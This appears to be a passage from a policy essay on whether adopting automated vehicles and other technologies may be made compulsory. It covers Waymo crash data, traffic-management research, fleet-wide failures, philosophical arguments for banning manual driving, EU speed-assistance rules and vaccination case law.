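The result also depends on who holds out. The calculation treats the remaining drivers as average, but they might be careful enthusiasts or people who like to speed. If encounters involving them were twice as harmful as average, getting the last tenth to adopt would cut the remaining harm by 62% instead of 42%. A government could reduce that harm by taking licences away from the worst drivers, without making everyone else adopt.

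### The 78 serious Waymo crashes

Waymo's safety record so far owes almost nothing to other people adopting automated cars, because its cars achieved it with hardly any others around them. The crashes they still have give some idea of how much wider adoption would improve safety.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed the reports that Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In that time its driverless cars probably covered more than 100 million miles and had 78 crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag:

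- In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In half of these, the Waymo had stopped at a stop sign or traffic light.
- In 12, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction.
- In 12, someone ran into a moving Waymo, for example by turning left across its path.
- In 2, nothing hit the Waymo.
- In 4, the fault was mixed or unclear.

In at least 72 of the 78 crashes, or 92%, somebody else ran into the Waymo. Most of these crashes seem to have resulted from the other driver's mistake, but some of the Waymos had stopped in a bad place, and one had braked for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. The only case in which a moving Waymo hit someone and could plausibly share the blame was in Santa Monica, where it struck a child near a school at 6 mph after braking from 17 mph.

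One of the two crashes without contact shows how an automated car can cause a crash between two human drivers. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't cleared to use, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Under the two-car model, this would count as a crash between human drivers, although it would not have happened without the Waymo.

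The review relies on Waymo's own descriptions, and Jang's study of such reports found that they often make it unclear which vehicle hit the other. But if all 72 crashes would have been avoided had the other vehicle been automated, the rate for two automated cars would be about 0.2 × 6/78, or 0.015, instead of 0.05. At 90% adoption, human drivers would then be involved in 79% of the remaining harm, which strengthens the case for universal adoption.

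Automatic emergency braking might have prevented some of the same crashes more cheaply, while letting owners go on driving themselves. It roughly halves rear-end crashes, so fitting it to the cars that hit Waymos from behind might have prevented up to 24 of the 78. The real number would be lower, because some of those cars must already have had it. Automating every car would not have prevented all of these crashes either. In one, a motorcycle hit the rear of a Waymo that was pulling into a car park, and the rider died after being thrown in front of another car.

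### Junctions without traffic lights

Some benefits of automation require nearly everyone to adopt it. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes a junction where cars book a path across. An approaching car radios its size, speed and expected arrival time to a computer at the junction. The computer simulates the car's path and confirms the booking if the path is free. A car without a booking must wait. If every car is automated, the junction needs no traffic lights, and cars from all directions can cross at once, narrowly missing one another.

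Human drivers can't book a path through the junction, so it keeps its lights for them, and the computer reserves every path that a green light allows, even if nobody is using it. In Dresner and Stone's simulations, drivers waited no longer than at ordinary lights when half of them were human, but the average saving was modest. Delays fell much further when fewer than a tenth were human, because the computer could then give a green light to one lane at a time. If twelve lanes get five seconds each, a human driver who just misses her turn waits 55 seconds. When 5% of drivers were human, those drivers waited longer than at ordinary lights, except in heavy traffic.

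In *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections*, Sharon and Stone (2017) tried to make the idea useful sooner by adding sensors that count the cars in each lane. If a sensor counts five cars and only four have requested a booking, the computer assumes that at least one has a human driver. If a lane has no human drivers, the computer can let other cars cross that lane's path. In simulation, this shortened delays for automated cars even when they were only 1% of traffic, but it didn't reduce congestion until they were more than 10%.

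The counting method is safe if a message gets lost, because the computer then treats an automated car as human-driven and only wastes some time. It is less safe if a sensor misses a motorcycle, because the lane will look free of human drivers. Sharon and Stone also have to forbid human drivers from changing lanes near the junction, but drivers will sometimes do it anyway, and a real junction would have to handle that.

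Their figures also suggest that congestion could be reduced more easily by repainting the arrows on the road to give human drivers more choice about which lanes they turn from. In heavy traffic with a strict rule about turning lanes, the junction handled 4,983 cars an hour when nobody had an automated car and 5,804 when half of drivers did. With a more flexible rule, it handled 6,242 without any automated cars. Yet Sharon and Stone suggest that a city wanting to encourage early adoption should choose the strict rule for human drivers, since it gives automated cars a bigger advantage.

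These gains are in time, not safety. Dresner and Stone estimate that their system would cut collisions at junctions by over 80%, but nearly all of that reduction comes from assuming that automated cars eliminate driver error. They cite a report that drivers cause 95% of accidents. If the other 5% still happened and each involved 3.23 cars instead of one, as in one of their simulations, the number of crashed cars would fall by 84%. The same automated cars would be safer at an ordinary junction, because the booking system packs cars so closely that one failure can involve several of them.

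A junction can be made safe while people still drive through it. *Safe Intersection Management for Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-Driven and Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) formally proves the safety of a design that keeps traffic lights and lets human drivers change speed at any time. Parks-Young and Sharon (2022), in *Intersection Management Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles*, extended the car-counting design to lights that adjust their timing to traffic and calculated how much the timing could vary safely.

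A city can also stop holdouts from waiting much longer than everyone else. In *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025) trained software to control traffic lights and penalised it when human drivers and automated cars waited for different lengths of time. If one group waits 30 seconds and the other 20, the penalty is (30 − 20)/30, or a third. In simulation, the average delay still fell by 24% compared with traditional methods.

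### Smoothing traffic with a few cars

Other drivers can benefit when only a few cars are automated. On a busy road, when one driver brakes slightly, the driver behind brakes harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels backwards through the traffic. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) produced such waves by having 21 or 22 people drive around a 260-metre circle. They then had one car hold a steady speed close to the average, leaving a gap in front that absorbed the braking.

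In the best run, heavy braking fell from 8.58 events per vehicle per kilometre to 0.12, and 14% more cars passed each hour. A simpler controller that needed no information from outside the car cut heavy braking by 74% but slowed the traffic slightly. These figures compare the period when waves first appeared with the best period afterwards, in single runs of a few minutes, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. The waves came back when the researchers raised the target speed from 7.5 to 8 metres per second.

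The car didn't need to be automated either. In another run, a trained driver tried to hold 14 and then 16 miles per hour, and heavy braking fell by 76%. A refuser could therefore provide much of this benefit by leaving a longer gap, although other drivers might cut into it on a road with several lanes.

A motorway trial near Nashville in November 2022 put 100 automated cars into the morning rush hour. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, in one of four lanes. Over the 1.4 km behind it, the variance in speed was half that of the traffic in front. The effect was strongest within 400 metres, and stop-and-go waves began to reappear at about 600. If cars are 20 metres apart, 600 metres holds 30 of them, so automating roughly 3% of cars, evenly spread along every lane, might be enough to keep traffic smooth. That fits the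 1% to 3% share the researchers expected in the trial.

Smoother traffic should reduce rear-end crashes, but Hayat and colleagues measured speeds rather than crashes, and one car on one morning is limited evidence. The other established aim is to save fuel. *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles(CAV) In California* (2024), a research note from Caltrans, the state's transport department, reports simulations in which a 5% share of such cars cut energy use on a Californian freeway by 10%.

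### Vehicle-to-vehicle radio

Vehicle-to-vehicle radio is probably the strongest safety argument for universal adoption. Both cars need the radio, so if a fraction `p` of cars have it, it can help in only `p²` of encounters. The first tenth of cars to get the radio adds one percentage point to that coverage, and the last tenth adds 19. Covering half of all encounters requires 71% of cars to have it, which would take about 12 years if 6% of the cars on the road were replaced each year and every new one had a radio.

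This is a steep curve, but it has no point below which the radio is useless. It also assumes that cars must talk directly to each other. A city can remove that requirement at a dangerous junction by installing a sensor and a radio that alert equipped cars to unequipped ones. The system can then help whenever at least one of the two cars has a radio. The chance of that is `1 − (1 − p)²`, which is 19% when a tenth of cars have it, 75% when half do and 99% when nine-tenths do, so the last adopters add very little.

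*COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulated automated cars that send their planned paths to a roadside computer, which combines them with its own view of the other traffic, including cyclists and pedestrians. If two plans conflict, the computer can send one car a safer path. It also resolves stand-offs, such as when two overcautious cars each wait for the other. In simulations with seven driving systems, this reduced safety violations by 88% on average.

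The roadside computer can't control human-driven cars or pedestrians, so it has to protect them by changing what the automated cars do. This is reasonable, but it works only where a city has installed the equipment, and only if the sensors detect people correctly and the software predicts their movements well. On a country road with no roadside unit, the radio would still work only if both cars had it.

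### Why vaccination is different

Vaccination is a tempting comparison, because it also protects people who don't adopt. But infections multiply, and this creates a real threshold. Suppose each infected person would infect `R` others if nobody were immune. If a fraction `v` of people are immune and everyone mixes evenly, each case leads to `R(1 − v)` new ones. An outbreak shrinks if that number is below 1, which requires

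`v > 1 − 1/R`

For a disease as contagious as measles, with an `R` of about 15, the threshold is 93% immunity. At 90%, each case leads to 1.5 more, and the tenth round of infection produces nearly 60 new cases for each original one. At 95%, each case leads to 0.75 more, and an outbreak that starts with one person dies out after about four cases on average. A few holdouts can therefore turn a small cluster into an epidemic.

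Car crashes don't spread the way infections do. A human driver who hits a robotaxi doesn't turn its passengers into bad drivers, so there is no level of adoption below which safety suddenly collapses. Anyone who argues for universal automation by comparing it with vaccination needs to show that the harm spreads. It might spread through malicious software, if infected cars could infect others. Even then, the dangerous holdouts would be connected cars without the latest security patch, since an old car with no wireless connection wouldn't pass the software on.

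Even vaccination doesn't require everyone to take part. With an R of 15, about 7% of people can remain without immunity, which leaves room for those who can't have the vaccine for medical reasons. People without immunity need to be spread out, because a school where a third of the children are unvaccinated can have an outbreak even if the country's overall immunity is well above the threshold.

### When every car fails at once

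Keeping some non-adopters may also improve safety, because human drivers make mistakes at different times and for different reasons, while thousands of cars with the same software can fail together. In April 2026, cars from Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways. Understanding AI reports that this seems to have caused several crashes. If every car in Wuhan had belonged to that fleet, people would have had no other cars to leave in, and ambulances could have been stuck behind the stopped cars.

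Dresner and Stone studied a smaller version of this problem by stopping one car in a simulated junction with six lanes in each direction. The other cars relied on their bookings and kept entering the junction. After a minute, roughly 25% of cars had crashed when 5% had human drivers, compared with 15% when all were automated. Fewer cars crashed in the mixed junction, about 49 compared with 91, but it had only a third of the traffic. About 200 cars would arrive there in a minute, compared with 600 at the fully automated junction.

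Better design made far more difference. When the junction's computer stopped accepting bookings after the first crash, the average pile-up in fully automated traffic fell from 91 cars to about three. When it also warned every car, the average fell below two. These results assume that the computer learns of the crash immediately. With a five-second delay, the warning added little to the effect of refusing new bookings.

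Having several independent companies also protects against failures. Suppose a company's software has a 1% chance each year of a fault that stops all its cars. If one company runs every car in the country, that is also the chance that they all stop. If four companies run a quarter each and their faults are independent, the chance that all four fail in the same year is one in 100 million, although the chance that at least one fails rises to about 4%. In practice, the companies may share a mobile network or a supplier of maps, so a regulator should check what they have in common.

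Keeping human drivers as insurance leads to many deaths by comparison. In the country with 10,000 deaths a year, letting a tenth of cars remain human-driven results in about 365 additional deaths annually. If a total failure happened once every ten years, those drivers would have to prevent about 3,650 deaths each time to make up for it. That seems unlikely if the failure just makes cars stop. It is easier to imagine if an attacker took control of the cars, but human drivers would be on the same roads and might be among the victims.

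In a shutdown, a city most needs its ambulances, fire engines and tow trucks to keep moving. These should have manual controls and crews who practise using them, since someone who drives once a year is a poor backup. People who still drive every day would be useful in an evacuation, but a city could train enough emergency drivers without relying on a tenth of the population to refuse automation.

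## Judging whether adoption may be made compulsory

People who still drive might help in a rare emergency, but they put others at risk every day. Some philosophers have concluded that once automated cars are clearly safer, governments should ban manual driving on public roads. Such a ban would go well beyond most safety laws, because millions of people drive every day and many depend on it.

### The argument for a ban

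The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard made the best-known case for a ban in a paper that Monash University (2018) sent to Australia's National Transport Commission. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People may risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't consented.
2. The public tolerates the danger of driving only as far as transport and convenience require it, which is why people support laws against drink-driving.
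3. Once automated cars endanger other people less than human drivers do, anyone who takes the wheel adds a danger that transport no longer requires.
4. Manual driving is then wrong, and should be illegal.

At that point, they write, human drivers will be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots". An automated car that sometimes drove as if tired or distracted by a phone would be at least as safe as a human driver, but no regulator would approve it if a better version were available.

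Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to create pressure for a ban on human driving. A pedestrian hit by a car that could have driven itself might sue the driver for taking control, or the manufacturer for making that possible. Insurance would also cost more for people who insisted on driving. But they don't expect a government to outlaw every old car overnight, since the average American car was already more than 11 years old when they wrote. They think it more likely that new cars will have to be self-driving, with no manual option, or that the law will forbid people to drive a car that can drive itself.

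Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also support a ban. They use a thought experiment about a hand grenade to argue that the risk in ordinary traffic is too large to dismiss, and that people don't accept such risks without some compensation. Today's drivers could be said to compensate one another, because they all endanger each other and all get to drive. A robotaxi passenger gets a worse deal, because she bears the risk from human drivers without imposing the same risk on them.

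Their ban would cover only regular traffic, and they try to reconcile it with people's fondness for driving. Enthusiasts could still drive on racetracks and closed roads, for example. *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?* reaches a similar position by defending a right to drive but confining it to non-public roads because of the harm that drivers do to others.

### How much danger a driver adds

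In 2014, US traffic crashes killed 32,675 people over 3,026 billion vehicle miles, or about one person per 93 million miles. If half of the dead were people other than the driver who caused the crash, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of killing another person that year, and about a 1 in 370 chance over fifty years.

Automated cars would remove only part of that risk. If they cut it by 82%, in line with Waymo's figure for injury crashes, choosing to drive would add a risk of about 1 in 23 million on a ten-mile trip. If every driver in the country made that choice, it would cause about 13,000 deaths a year. The small risk on each trip is why a careful driver doesn't feel like a wrongdoer, but the national total matters more to a legislature, which makes rules for everybody's trips at once.

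The comparison with drunkenness depends on how one measures the danger. Suppose alcohol makes a driver four times as likely to crash. If a sober driver's risk is 1, a drunk driver's is 4 and an automated car's is 0.18. A sober driver is then 5.6 times as dangerous as the automated car, a bigger ratio than between drunk and sober. But drinking adds 3 to the risk, while driving sober instead of using the automated car adds only 0.82. A cyclist has reason to care about the added risk, so in this example "drunk robots" exaggerates the wrong of driving sober by a factor of nearly four.

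Comparing automated cars with the average driver can also mislead. Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that young or reckless drivers cause most deaths, so an automated car could be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. If most drivers crash at 56% of the average rate, as in the earlier example, putting everyone in cars that crash at 70% of that rate would save lives overall but make the careful majority more dangerous to other people. They expect technology to close this gap quickly. Waymo appears to have closed it on the city streets where it operates, but not yet on freeways or country roads.

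### Whether a safer alternative makes driving wrong

Surgeons did nothing wrong by operating without anaesthetic before ether and chloroform became available in the 1840s. They would do something terrible by operating that way now. Turner (2025), in *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, uses this example to argue that technology can turn an acceptable practice into a wrongful one. According to Turner, it is wrong to continue a harmful practice once an alternative is

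- affordable;
- accessible;
- functionally equivalent, meaning that it does the same job; and
- less harmful.

Turner adds that the harm must be significant, and the alternative must reduce it significantly. The worse the harm, the less closely the alternative has to match the original. Without these qualifications, the principle would imply that every holiday or hobby is wrong if someone could replace it with a slightly safer one.

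An automated car serves a commuter who only wants to get to work as well as a manual one does, and it lets her sleep on the way, but it can't replace a manual car for a man who drives for the pleasure of handling it. Turner doesn't settle how much weight manual control should get. It seems fair to give it some, but less than a pedestrian's life.

Affordability is a more serious problem for a ban. Suppose the home carer's old hatchback costs her 40p a mile and a robotaxi would cost £1.50. Over 8,000 miles a year, switching would cost her an extra £8,800. If she lives in a village with no robotaxis, she can't switch at all. In either case she does nothing wrong by driving, though perhaps someone in the city does if they could easily take a cheap automated ride instead.

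Turner also points out that a practice can be wrong without deserving a legal ban. The principle can support a mandate when people fail to switch voluntarily, and Turner's clearest example is the seat belt. Driving with a belt is almost the same activity as driving without one. Giving up driving is a much larger change, so a government needs stronger reasons to require it.

### The pleasure-drive argument

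Defenders of a right to drive often begin with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which permits the state to restrict people only to prevent harm to others. On a common reading, "harm" means violating somebody's rights. They accept that people have a right not to face significant unnecessary risks, but deny that a careful driver violates that right. After all, a jogger might knock someone over on the pavement when he could have used the treadmill in his garage, but hardly anyone thinks he wrongs his neighbours by going out.

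They then compare two drives. A man who drives purely for fun imposes some risk, `X`, on other people, when he could have stayed at home and endangered practically nobody. If he drives himself the same distance to work instead of taking an automated car, which would impose a lower risk, `Y`, he adds only `X − Y`. That is less than `X`, so anyone who accepts the pleasure drive should also accept the commute.

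The arithmetic is right, but the argument depends on the pleasure drive remaining acceptable. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) notes that philosophers usually treat driving as a clear example of a permissible risk and would reject a theory that forbade it. But they formed that intuition when nobody could make the trip in a safer car.

The argument also focuses on the size of the risk and leaves out how easily the driver could avoid it. Someone who drives one mile at 35 mph in a 30 mph zone probably endangers people less than someone who goes for a 200-mile pleasure drive. The law still rightly forbids the speeding, because the speeding driver could avoid that risk by arriving 17 seconds later. If an automated ride became as cheap and convenient as driving, avoiding the extra risk of manual driving would be nearly as easy. Until then, the defenders of driving have the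 stronger case when the driver is in the carer's position.

### Objections from liberty, dependence and conscience

Some people value driving as a skill and a form of independence. Matthew Crawford, a mechanic and philosopher who wrote *Why We Drive*, thinks driverless cars would change how people understand themselves even if no government used them to control anyone's movements (Mind Matters News, 2020). UnHerd (2019) reported that the Human Driving Association, which wanted a constitutional right to drive, already had 10,000 members.

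Supporters of a ban on human driving can reply that people could keep the skill by driving on racetracks, where they wouldn't endanger the public. People still ride horses for pleasure, though few ride them to work. But track time is expensive, and driving laps doesn't replace driving to visit family. A government that bans driving should admit that it is taking away something of real value.

The fear of surveillance is more political. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, reports that the conservative writer Charles C. W. Cooke warns that the state will someday try to ban people from driving. Cooke wants a constitutional amendment to protect the right to drive, because he fears that people would otherwise live in a kind of electronic Panopticon, a prison where a guard can watch every inmate.

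Phones and number-plate cameras can already track people who drive themselves, so a strong privacy law would protect more people than a right to drive. Dependence on robotaxi companies is harder to fix, because a company can refuse to carry someone. If three companies provided every car in a town and shared a list of banned customers, a mistaken fraud alert could leave someone unable to get to work. Before a government banned driving, it would have to require the companies to carry everyone, let people appeal to a human, and limit what the companies could do with trip records.

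In *The Moral Argument(s) against Driverless Cars*, Jordan discusses the complaints of the Safe Street Rebels, a San Francisco group that disables robotaxis with traffic cones. They include surveillance, poor accessibility and a lack of legal accountability. Jordan thinks each complaint could be addressed, partly by better technology. If so, the complaints are conditions for a ban on human driving rather than permanent objections to it. The companies should have to meet those conditions before a ban takes effect, because they will have little reason to do so once their customers have no choice.

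A ban could also be unfair to poor drivers, who own the oldest cars. Supporters can answer that people too poor to own any car walk and cycle beside the traffic, and would gain safety without paying for it. Both points are true, and they favour a subsidy for drivers like the carer, which would protect pedestrians without making her pay for their safety out of wages that can't cover it.

Finally, some people object to automated cars on principle. Dakota Digital Academy's *A duty to use autonomous vehicles* argues that requiring people to buy and use one is an extraordinary demand that needs extraordinary evidence. A ban on manual driving is technically a milder demand, because an objector could still cycle or take a bus with a human driver. Those are real options in a city, but the ban would amount to compulsion for someone who lives twenty miles from the nearest hospital and has no bus.

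A driver who refuses to switch for reasons of conscience is no less dangerous than one who refuses for other reasons. If one driver in a thousand were exempt and all the others switched, exempt drivers would cause about 13 of the 13,000 avoidable deaths a year in the earlier calculation. A country might accept those deaths in order to respect conscience, but it could reasonably require exempt drivers to use a speed limiter.

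### Making human driving more like automated driving

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids suggest that it may be better to make human driving more like automated driving. Their measures include speed limiters, alcohol locks that stop drunk drivers from starting the car, and collision warnings that alert drivers to hazards an automated car would detect. They object that engineers mostly discuss making automated cars behave like people. Some have proposed cars that break minor traffic rules to fit in, but Nyholm and Smids argue that designers shouldn't copy dangerous or illegal behaviour.

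Nyholm and Smids anticipate two objections. One is that speed limiters take away drivers' freedom, as a Canadian truck driver argued in court after he was ordered to fit one. They answer that nobody has a legal or moral freedom to speed, so a limiter removes only the physical ability to do it. The other is that human dignity includes obeying the law by choice. They reply that traffic isn't an area where people chiefly value that choice, and that drivers would still have plenty of other rules to follow voluntarily.

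If automated cars prove much safer, they think, people will have a new duty either to switch or to take extra precautions when they drive. This is more attractive than a ban because it gives the carer an option she can afford. The precautions also weaken the case for a later ban. If limiters, alcohol locks and automatic braking together reduced a human driver's risk from 1 to 0.6, replacing her with an automated car with a risk of 0.18 would remove 0.42 instead of 0.82, about half as much.

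### Europe's speed assistance rules

The European Union has tried a mild version of this idea by requiring Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) in new cars. ISA identifies the speed limit and reacts when the driver exceeds it. Depending on the car, it may sound a warning, push the accelerator back against the driver's foot or reduce engine power. The requirement took effect for new models in July 2022 and for all new cars in July 2024, with cars already on the road exempt, according to BVRLA's *Mandatory measures on new cars from July* (2024), a notice from a British vehicle-leasing association.

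The rule requires manufacturers to install the system, but every version must let the driver override it and switch it off for the current journey, as ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* explains. Drivers could still overrule the system in October 2026, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026), whose title includes the claim that the system must win trust before it can save lives.

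*New IAG study* (Hines, 2026) reports an Australian insurer's finding that 60% of drivers disable safety systems, and its estimate that leaving them on could prevent 7,850 casualties. If 60% of drivers turned off a device that would otherwise prevent a fifth of their crashes, total crashes would fall by 8% instead of 20%. The lost benefit could be larger if the drivers who turn it off are also the ones who speed.

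Some people who refuse these systems have a good reason. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, found that the MG ZS displayed the wrong speed limit one time in four, according to *Speed limit warning fail* (Hyde, 2026). That was only one model, but a driver who hears a false alarm on every trip will soon ignore the real ones.

The EU may eventually go further. Auto Świat's *Nie zmusili kierowców do przepisowej jazdy*, a Polish report based on leaks about the European Commission's plans, describes a version that would brake when the driver exceeded the limit. *EU Wants To Slow Down Fast Drivers Using Satellites In Orbit* (Hughes, 2026) gives 2030 as the earliest date for limits controlled by satellite positioning. As of July 2026, these were only reported plans. Accuracy matters far more for such systems than for a warning, because a car that mistook a 70 mph motorway for a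 20 mph street and braked would endanger the driver behind. Drivers should keep the override until such mistakes are very rare.

A government could also leave careful drivers alone and require limiters only for people who have shown that they need one. Jervis reports in *Stop dangerous drivers with compulsory speed limiters in their cars* that British police caught more than 270,000 people in a year driving above 40 mph in 30 mph zones, and that campaigners want to use technology to stop repeat offenders. A car has 78% more kinetic energy at 40 mph than at 30 mph. Offenders would have little reason to object to a limiter if the alternative were losing their licence.

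Other compulsory equipment protects bystanders while requiring little of the driver. Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the EU have needed emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). But if 6% of cars are replaced each year, it will take more than eight years for half of the cars on the road to have this braking.

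### Subsidies, zones and priority

Paying people to switch avoids most of the objections to compulsion, but paying everyone is expensive. In the country imagined earlier, automating the last tenth of cars would save about 365 lives a year. If that tenth is 10 million cars and each owner needs a $5,000 grant, the total is $50 billion. Over ten years, that comes to nearly $14 million for each life saved, not counting pedestrians, who would also benefit. A government could spend less by limiting grants to people on low incomes, as long as richer holdouts had some other reason to switch.

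Zones can provide that reason. In August 2023, London extended a £12.50 daily charge for older, more polluting vehicles to the whole city, and it offered residents up to £2,000 for scrapping such a car. A city could similarly charge for manual driving in its centre. Unlike a ban, a charge would let a plumber with a van full of tools drive there on the days he needed to. But the carer would pay £2,875 a year if she worked there five days a week for 46 weeks, so she would need a discount or an exemption.

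Governments can also give adopters priority. California let people drive electric cars alone in carpool lanes until the end of September 2025. This costs a government little, but the advantage shrinks as more people qualify and the lane fills up. Priority is a fair incentive only if non-adopters lose time or money rather than safety. A driver kept out of a carpool lane arrives later, but a balloonist might be killed if drones have right of way over aircraft that don't broadcast their position, as a US proposal would allow.

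### What vaccination law allows

For more than a century, courts have ruled on when a government may make people accept something for the safety of others. In 1902, during a smallpox outbreak, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered its residents to get vaccinated. A pastor named Henning Jacobson refused, and a court fined him five dollars. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two.

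The court held that individual liberty doesn't include a right to endanger the community, but it required a health measure to have a real and substantial connection to the danger. The judges also indicated that a state could not force vaccination on someone whose health the vaccine would seriously harm. Jacobson faced a fine, and nobody vaccinated him by force.

Later rulings extended the principle. In *Zucht v. King* (1922), the US Supreme Court let San Antonio keep unvaccinated children out of school even though there was no outbreak. In *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the state could fine parents who refused routine childhood vaccinations and exclude their children from nursery school.

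The principle can also be abused. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court cited *Jacobson* to justify forcibly sterilising a young woman whom officials had called feeble-minded. She endangered nobody, and the operation was permanent. A court that accepts a small fine during an epidemic shouldn't therefore permit whatever officials describe as good for the public.

Whether adoption may be made compulsory also depends on which part of the government issues the order. On 13 January 2022, the US Supreme Court allowed a federal COVID-19 vaccination rule for staff at health facilities that received federal money. The same day, it blocked a federal rule that required large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested, because Congress had not clearly given the workplace-safety agency that power. A US agency that tried to ban manual driving without a new law could be blocked for the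 same reason, however good its crash figures were.

American law on religious objections remains unsettled. In December 2025, the Supreme Court told a lower court to reconsider a case brought by Amish families against New York's school vaccination law, which has no religious exemption.

Vaccination rulings support the idea that a state may restrict people who endanger others, but a ban on driving would be a different kind of burden from a vaccination, which takes a few minutes. The ban would limit where the carer can work for the rest of her life, so a court should expect the government to show that she has another way to get to work.

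### Laws that protect non-adopters

Other laws require businesses or governments to keep serving people who don't adopt a technology. Massachusetts has banned shops from refusing cash since 1978, and New York City has since 2020. Norway strengthened customers' right to pay in cash in October 2024, with exceptions for places such as unstaffed shops. In June 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to a life offline.

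Drivers have no comparable protection in the United States. The campaigns for a right to drive had not produced a constitutional amendment by December 2026.

A right to drive is also harder to justify than a right to pay in cash. A shop that takes coins has to keep a till and carry money to the bank, but customers who pay in cash endanger nobody. If a city guaranteed a right to drive, the people who used it would injure some pedestrians. The cash laws are a better model for a right to use automated transport without a smartphone. A pensioner should be able to book a robotaxi by telephone and pay the fare in cash, particularly if the law no longer lets her drive.

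### Six questions to ask about a mandate

A government considering a mandate should be able to answer six questions. It should carry the burden of proof because it is proposing to use force. If people who refuse pose no serious risk to others, the mandate fails on the first question and the government doesn't need to consider the rest.

| Question | Banning manual driving | Requiring aircraft to broadcast | Requiring patients to accept AI |
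|---|---|---|---|
| Do refusers seriously endanger others? | Yes, taken together | Yes, in busy airspace | Rarely |
| Would the mandate reduce the danger? | Yes, where automated cars work well | Yes, but transmitters can fail | Hardly |
| Would something milder do? | Much of the work | In quiet areas, perhaps | Yes, care without AI |
| Who would pay? | Mostly owners of older cars | Pilots, unless drone companies do | Patients, in privacy and choice |
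| Who would need an exemption? | People with no usable alternative | Aircraft that can't carry the equipment | Anyone who objects |
| Could the government undo it? | Only slowly | Fairly easily | Not once others have copied the records |

### Manual driving

A national ban on manual driving would fail this test today. Robotaxis serve only some cities, and California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026. Governments also haven't fully used milder measures, such as speed limiters for repeat offenders and better automatic brakes. They don't yet know how much danger would remain after those measures, so they can't say how many lives a ban would save.

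Sparrow and Howard point out a difficulty with waiting for proof that automated cars are safer than today's drivers. The cars might be safer only once all the human drivers have gone, which is hard to test while people are still driving. A city could get around this by closing one district to manual driving for a year and comparing injuries there with those in similar districts. The count should include injuries on surrounding streets, in case displaced drivers cause more of them there.

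A district could pass the test much sooner than a country. If buses and automated taxis already served every street in a city centre, at no more than the cost of driving, a ban there would take little from most people. The city could exempt ambulances, disabled people with specially adapted cars, and tradespeople whose tools won't fit in a taxi. If the trial worked, the city could extend the zone to areas with equally good alternatives.

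A later national law could require new cars to drive themselves but exempt existing cars. The carer could then keep her hatchback until it wore out, and by then she might be able to afford a used automated car. The change would still be hard to reverse, because people would stop learning to drive and manufacturers would stop making steering wheels. The law should therefore expire after a few years unless the legislature renews it, and the government should keep enough driving instructors and manual emergency vehicles to recover if the law proves to be a mistake.

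### Aircraft broadcasting

A broadcasting mandate burdens a refuser much less, because a pilot with a transmitter still flies the plane herself. Near a busy airport, one aircraft that isn't broadcasting can endanger an airliner full of people who cannot protect themselves. The existing US requirement to broadcast there is easy to justify, and so is narrowing the exemption for routine military flights.

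The case is weaker over farmland because there are fewer aircraft to hit and drones can carry sensors. Once pilots can buy a cheap, anonymous beacon, a wider mandate could pass the test if drone companies paid for the beacons. If 50,000 aircraft each needed a $500 beacon, the total cost would be $25 million, or $25 for each of a million commercial drones. Paraglider pilots who couldn't carry a beacon would need an exemption, so drones would still have to detect and avoid them.

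The mandate would also be easy to undo. If the beacons proved unreliable or the police misused the signals, the government could let pilots switch them off the next day, and everyone would still know how to fly.

### AI in medical care

A patient who refuses to let AI read her mammogram mainly endangers herself. It would be strange to let her refuse surgery but require her to accept the AI. Her refusal may take up a radiologist's time, but a hospital can plan for that.

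A government could more easily justify a mandate on hospitals than one on patients. If further trials showed that AI screening saved lives, a health service could require every hospital to offer it and still let each patient refuse. This would help people who want the technology but live near a hospital that hasn't bought it.

Compulsory sharing of medical records needs a separate answer, because missing records can make a model worse for other people. But the error in national averages is probably small, so a government should try the milder remedies first. Compulsion would also be irreversible in practice, because a hospital can't reliably recall a record that several companies have copied.

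The answer could change when one patient's refusal endangers other patients. Suppose a hospital uses software to compare laboratory results and spot an infection spreading through a ward. If an infected patient could withdraw her results, the software might miss the link between two other cases, and more people might fall ill. The reasoning in *Jacobson* applies here much better than it does to a mammogram. If staff couldn't do the infection check by hand in time, the hospital could reasonably include her results in it. The hospital could still keep AI out of her diagnosis and her records out of commercial training data.
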